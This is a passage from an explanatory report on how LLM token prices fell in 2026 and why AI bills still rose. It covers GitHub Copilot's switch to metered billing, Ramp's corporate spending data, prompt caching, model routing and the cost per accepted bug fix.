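Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore took the fall in open models' prices as the technical part of the decline, and any additional fall among all models as a sign of market effects. They then divided the technical part by the improvement in hardware, using an estimate that the cost of the same computing performance drops by 30% a year. What remained they attributed to algorithms. The factors in the last three rows multiply to the total:

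| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Competition and other market effects | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The two benchmarks give encouragingly similar estimates for algorithms, but the estimates are rough. For open models on GPQA Diamond, the 90% range for the yearly fall is a factor of 2.2 to 9.6. This overlaps almost entirely with the range for all models, so the contribution of competition there could be zero. The results also depend on counting only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Including every open model reduces the yearly factor on GPQA Diamond from 4.6 to 1.2, which is less than expected from hardware alone.

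"Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and market effects, including serving software such as vLLM, designs such as mixture of experts, and better training that lets a small model do what used to take a large one. The study can't separate their effects. Serving software alone can make a large difference. In 2026, engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of the model's release, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of that gain was catching up, because the software had worked badly at first.

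### Why the best model stays expensive

At Epoch AI's mix of input and output tokens, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, cost $20. The price of OpenAI's best model roughly halved in three and a half years, whereas the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell about 300-fold in 21 months.

The price of a given level of ability and the price of the best model move differently. Once one company has reached a given level, others can train smaller models to match it, and customers can switch between them. Each new best model, however, may be larger or reason for longer, which uses up some of the savings from better software, and its seller has few competitors for the hardest tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose over the same months in which the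 price of a given score fell.

Du's study found a similar split. The prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and those of mid-priced models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. However, Du defined the groups by price, so a flagship that falls below $5 per million input tokens leaves the group, and the flagship trend would look fairly flat even if prices were falling. The study's evidence on competition is more convincing. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and a few months later DeepSeek offered R1 at $0.55. DeepSeek's accounts suggest that even this price was well above the cost of running the model.

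*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) records how quickly prices fell in 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On 29 September, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable, at a fifth of the price. GPT-6 Luna, a small model released the same month, cost $0.10 and $0.50.

At 10,000 questions a day, the manuals bot would have cost $720 a day with the largest GPT-3 at its launch price. In September 2026 it would have cost about $152 with Astra and $1.52 with Luna, not counting any reasoning tokens. The company could afford several extra calls to Luna per question, for example to check an answer against the manual.

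### Price cuts in 2026

Better software explains only part of the 2026 price cuts. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. It had used GPT-5.6 to improve the software that runs the model. According to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, the improvements cut serving costs by 20% and made token generation over 15% more efficient through better speculative decoding. Even if the two gains multiply, they lower the cost of a token by only about 30%. The rest of Luna's price cut must have come from other savings or a lower profit margin.

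Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the cuts to pressure from cheaper Chinese open models. DeepSeek had cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in late May, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). Woolf observed that at its old price Luna would have compared badly with V4 Pro in OpenAI's chart of quality against cost.

Token prices fell in 2026 while the rent for AI chips rose, so cheaper hardware can't explain the cuts. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributed the fall to open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that lasting profits were unlikely soon. Developers therefore can't count on every cut being permanent. Global Times reported that AI companies had raised their prices earlier that year.

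## GitHub Copilot's move to metered billing: cheaper tokens, larger bills

Token prices fell in 2026, but many programmers faced larger AI bills, including some who used Copilot, a coding assistant from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects. Copilot originally completed lines of code for a flat $10 a month. By 2026 it also ran agents that could work on a program for hours, and on 1 June GitHub began charging for the tokens they used.

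### From a flat fee to credits

Microsoft was reportedly losing money on the flat fee by early 2023. TechRadar's *Microsoft is reportedly losing huge amounts of money on GitHub Copilot* cites a Wall Street Journal report of an average loss of $20 per user per month. If those users paid $10, each cost about $30 to serve on average. Some cost as much as $80, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Lost $20 for Every $10 Copilot AI Subscription*. These figures came from one unnamed person, so the exact loss is uncertain. But Latitude had the same problem with its flat fees for AI Dungeon.

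GitHub later limited heavy use by counting requests. Each plan included an allowance of "requests" and "premium requests", and expensive models used it up faster. But the system did not account for how long a model worked. According to TechSpot, a quick question and hours of work on a complex task each counted as a request against the same pool.

GitHub (2026) announced the change to metered billing on 27 April 2026, calling the old system "no longer sustainable". It explained that a short question and an agent session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that GitHub had absorbed much of the difference.

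Copilot now charges for input, output and cached tokens at each model's published API price. One credit is worth one cent, and each plan includes a monthly allowance. GitHub gave existing business customers extra credits for the first three months and later raised the allowances for individuals. The September figures come from Inferse's *GitHub Copilot in 2026*:

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits included in June | Credits included in late September |
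|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | – | $200 |
| Business, per user | $19 | $30 | $19 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $70 | $39 |

Code completions still cost no credits, but users who run out can no longer continue on a cheaper model. They have to buy more credits or wait for the next month.

### What users reported in June

Some subscribers used up a month's credits in less than a day, according to Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026). Others posted estimates from GitHub's preview tool showing that their previous monthly use would have cost thousands of dollars under the new prices. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* collected similar complaints; a hundredfold increase would raise the bill for a $10 plan to $1,000 a month.

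These reports come from people who chose to post, who were probably among the heaviest users. A subscriber who used only code completions would have seen no increase. The estimates value tokens at API prices, which may be higher than GitHub's own costs, but they do show how much some customers had been getting for a flat fee.

In *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026), Rob Sanfilippo, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, warns that token use is difficult to predict and govern. This problem affects lighter users too. A programmer can guess how many questions they will ask in a month, but not how many files an agent will read to answer them.

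### Why bills rose as tokens got cheaper

Suppose that a model costs $2 per million input tokens. To keep the sums simple, leave out the cost of output. A question of 2,000 tokens costs

2,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.004

or 0.4 cents. An agent resends much of what it has read with every call. If it makes 200 calls of 50,000 tokens each, it uses 10 million tokens, which cost $20. Sellers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. If nine tenths of the input qualifies for a tenth of the normal price, the session costs

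9 million × $0.20 / 1,000,000 + 1 million × $2 / 1,000,000 = $3.80

A $10 allowance therefore buys very different amounts of work:

| Use | Input tokens | Cost | Number that $10 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 2,000 | $0.004 | 2,500 |
| Agent session with caching | 10 million | $3.80 | 2.6 |
| Agent session without caching | 10 million | $20.00 | 0.5 |

A programmer who asked 20 questions a day used to spend 8 cents a day. Switching to one agent session a day, with caching, makes the daily cost 48 times as high. Even if the price of every token falls by 41%, as the average did between March and September 2026, the session still costs $2.24, or 28 times the old amount.

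### What American companies paid

Ramp, an American corporate card and expense software company, tracks AI spending by more than 70,000 business customers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the effective price per million tokens had fallen from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. The effective price is the average companies paid across all models, so it also falls when they switch to cheaper ones. The share of tokens from the most capable models had dropped from 53% in August to 45%.

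In August the 1% of firms that spent most on AI per employee spent a median of $7,205 per employee, 9.7% less than in July. Ramp pointed out that many engineers take holidays in August and that the figure for such a small group is volatile. Spending soon rose again. The table compares figures from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, published in June, with those for October from Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*:

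| Monthly AI spending per employee | June report | October |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |

All three figures rose by between 31% and 43%, while tokens kept getting cheaper. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found that the average token price fell by another 21% in a month but total AI spending rose by 1.65%, so companies must have used over a quarter more tokens than the month before.

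Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and its estimates depend on the method. Ramp elsewhere put the average price in April at 72 cents, which is hard to reconcile with a peak of $1.15 in March and a large fall over the summer. Ramp also has a commercial interest in the subject, since in July it launched a tool for tracking AI costs that it said could cut a company's monthly spending by 12% (Bacudo, 2026, *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*).

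Most of this use still seems to begin with an employee at work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reported that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. If agents were working around the clock without supervision, weekends should account for more. The data don't show how long each agent ran after an employee started it, so a few long sessions could make up much of a company's bill. But employees' choice of model and task evidently matters a lot, and a company can influence both.

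### Reusing the start of a prompt

The difference between the $20 session and the $3.80 one comes from prompt caching, in which the seller reuses the key-value cache from an earlier call. The model still generates a new answer each time.

The saving depends on how the developer arranges the prompt. Bellio (2026) explains in *The price of AI is not the cost of AI* that any change breaks the match with the cached text from that point onward. If the software puts the current time at the top, none of the text below it can come from the cache. Instructions and documents that stay the same therefore belong at the start, and the user's latest message at the end.

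Cached text also expires. Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes after its last use, and customers can pay to extend this to an hour. In the example above, a call with caching costs 1.9 cents, but if the programmer takes a ten-minute break and the cache expires, the next call costs 10 cents. A support bot with one customer every ten minutes would never benefit from a five-minute cache.

Companies appear to use caching heavily. According to Ramp, they paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 in April. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) lists the model's price as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so without discounts, even a company that bought only input would have paid $5. If nine tenths of the input came from a cache at a tenth of the price, input would average 95 cents per million tokens, and a small share of output could bring the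 overall average to $1.42.

Work that can wait may qualify for a batch rate, a lower price for jobs that the seller can run when it has spare capacity. Bellio suggests using it to generate tests or sort a backlog of bug reports overnight. The discount doesn't apply to an agent that a programmer is waiting for.

### Sending each task to a suitable model

Many companies now make a mid-priced model the default. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), Kharazian said that businesses were turning to models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Software can also choose a model for each task, which engineers call routing. An engineer at AT&T said in GitHub's publicity that developers often picked a powerful model for a complex task and forgot to switch back.

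GitHub (2026) released its own router, Copilot Fusion, on 28 October. It handles a task in one of three ways:

- **Single.** One model does the whole task.
- **Cascade.** A cheaper model makes a first attempt, and another model judges the result. If it is not good enough, a stronger model starts afresh.
- **Critique.** One model drafts an answer, a second reviews it, and the first revises it if necessary.

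GitHub charges for every model that Fusion uses, with a temporary 30% discount for paying subscribers. A critique can therefore cost more than a single attempt by the same model, unless it prevents a failure.

Artificial Analysis tested Fusion at its highest setting on a set of coding benchmarks. Franzen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, reports the results:

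| System | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Fusion Max | 60 | $5.59 |
| Devin Fusion | 62 | $8.00 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | about 62 | $11.42 |

Fusion used 7.2 million tokens per task, about half as many as Claude Code. It also cost about half as much, so the average price per token was nearly the same, at just under 80 cents per million. Almost all of the saving therefore came from using fewer tokens, even though routers are usually meant to send work to cheaper models.

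The gap is larger on FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to software projects, than in the overall score: Fusion scored 51 and Claude Code 56. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has promoted savings of up to 77%, but that is the best result from GitHub's own tests. A $5.59 task is still expensive for a subscriber on the $10 plan, whose $15 of credits would cover fewer than three such tasks before the discount.

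### When the cheap model fails

A price per task doesn't show whether the task succeeded. Bellio, who writes for IBM, gives an invented example: an assistant uses $30 of tokens on 100 bugs, and the team accepts 60 of its fixes. The token cost is 30 cents per task but 50 cents per accepted fix, and somebody still has to deal with the other 40 bugs.

If fixing a bug by hand costs $100, as Bellio also assumes, the 40 remaining bugs cost $4,000, so the $30 for tokens hardly matters. A model that cost ten times as much but fixed 70 bugs would cut the total from $4,030 to $3,300, before the cost of review. A manager who looked only at the AI bill would see it rise from $30 to $300 and might choose the wrong model.

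When a team repeats failed attempts until one succeeds, the average cost of an accepted result is

(cost of tokens + cost of review) / success rate

with both costs counted per attempt. The next example compares a cheap model with a strong one. Review takes three minutes of a developer's time, worth $5:

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
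| Cost per accepted fix, tokens only | $2.00 | $4.44 |
| Cost per accepted fix, with review | $12.00 | $10.00 |

The cheap model's token bill is less than half the strong model's, but the strong model is cheaper once the developer's time is included. The two break even when review costs $2.75 per attempt, which is less than two minutes of the developer's time. The formula understates the cheap model's cost because it assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If half of the bugs are too hard for the cheap model, retrying them adds to the bill without fixing them.

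Automatic tests change the result because they can reject a bad fix before a developer has to read it. Suppose they catch every failure at no cost, and the strong model can fix everything the cheap one can. A cascade then costs $1 for each first attempt and another $4 for the half that fail, an average of $3 per task. It still fixes 90% of the bugs, so each accepted fix costs $3.33 in tokens, a quarter less than with the strong model alone. Real tests miss some errors, and a judge model can approve a bad answer, so a cascade works best where mistakes are easy to detect, as in code with thorough tests.

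A company that answers customers' questions can do the same calculation. At 10,000 questions a day, the dishwasher company's manuals bot would cost about $150 a day more with GPT-6 Astra than with the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. If every wrong answer led to a $5 support call, Astra would pay for itself by making about 30 fewer errors a day than Luna, or 0.3% of the questions. That number would be lower if some errors cost far more than $5, for example by causing a customer to flood their kitchen. Whether Astra is worth the extra cost depends on the two models' error rates on the company's own questions.

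### Setting a budget

GitHub's business customers can pool their users' credits and set spending limits for the whole company, a department or a single user. When the pool runs out, the company can either pay for more use or block it. Some companies have cut back in other ways. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta closed their internal leaderboards of AI use in May, and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code.

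A hard limit protects a company from a runaway agent but can waste money. If a limit stops the $3.80 session after 150 of its 200 calls, the company has spent $2.85 and may have no usable result. Bellio makes the same objection to caps that end a task just before the agent finds a usable fix. A warning before the limit, with a summary of what the agent has done, would let the programmer decide whether to continue.

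Budgets also need to allow for discounts that expire. Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash is due to double on 1 January 2027, from $0.75 to $1.50 per million input tokens. Anthropic had also planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5, from $2 to $3 in September 2026, but it cancelled the increase in August, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

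### Relief for developers, risk for lenders

Cheaper tokens let developers afford to offer more products. PYMNTS compares the fall in token prices to the spread of broadband, where cheap basic connections attracted more new users than faster premium ones did. Ramp's data offer some support, since customer service teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian suspects that support chatbots explain the increase and expects such products to rely on cheap, fast models.

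The same fall in token prices threatens companies that borrowed to build data centres. When the price of a token drops by 41%, a seller has to sell 69% more tokens to keep the same revenue. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, warned that up to $300 billion of bonds could be vulnerable if token prices don't hold up, Roytburg reports. The bonds finance companies like CoreWeave that built data centres to rent out, in some cases before signing tenants.

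Volume has so far grown fast enough for total spending to rise, though only slightly in October. The revenue also depends on few customers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. SemiAnalysis also finds that the heaviest users account for most revenue, but thinks they are very unlikely to cut their API spending in 2026. Ramp's October figures for the top 1% support that view for now.

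It is also unclear how long the lowest prices can last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that these prices are below the cost of serving the models and that private lenders cover the difference. If so, some prices will have to rise when the lending stops. But a low price alone is not evidence of a subsidy, since DeepSeek's accounts for one day in 2025 showed that a very low price could be well above the cost of renting the chips.

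OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like to charge business customers only for completed work rather than by the token. Customers would no longer pay for failed attempts, and OpenAI would have a direct reason to use fewer tokens. But the two sides would have to agree on what counts as completed. A bug fix can pass every test and still fail a developer's review, and a support answer can satisfy a customer who doesn't know it is wrong.
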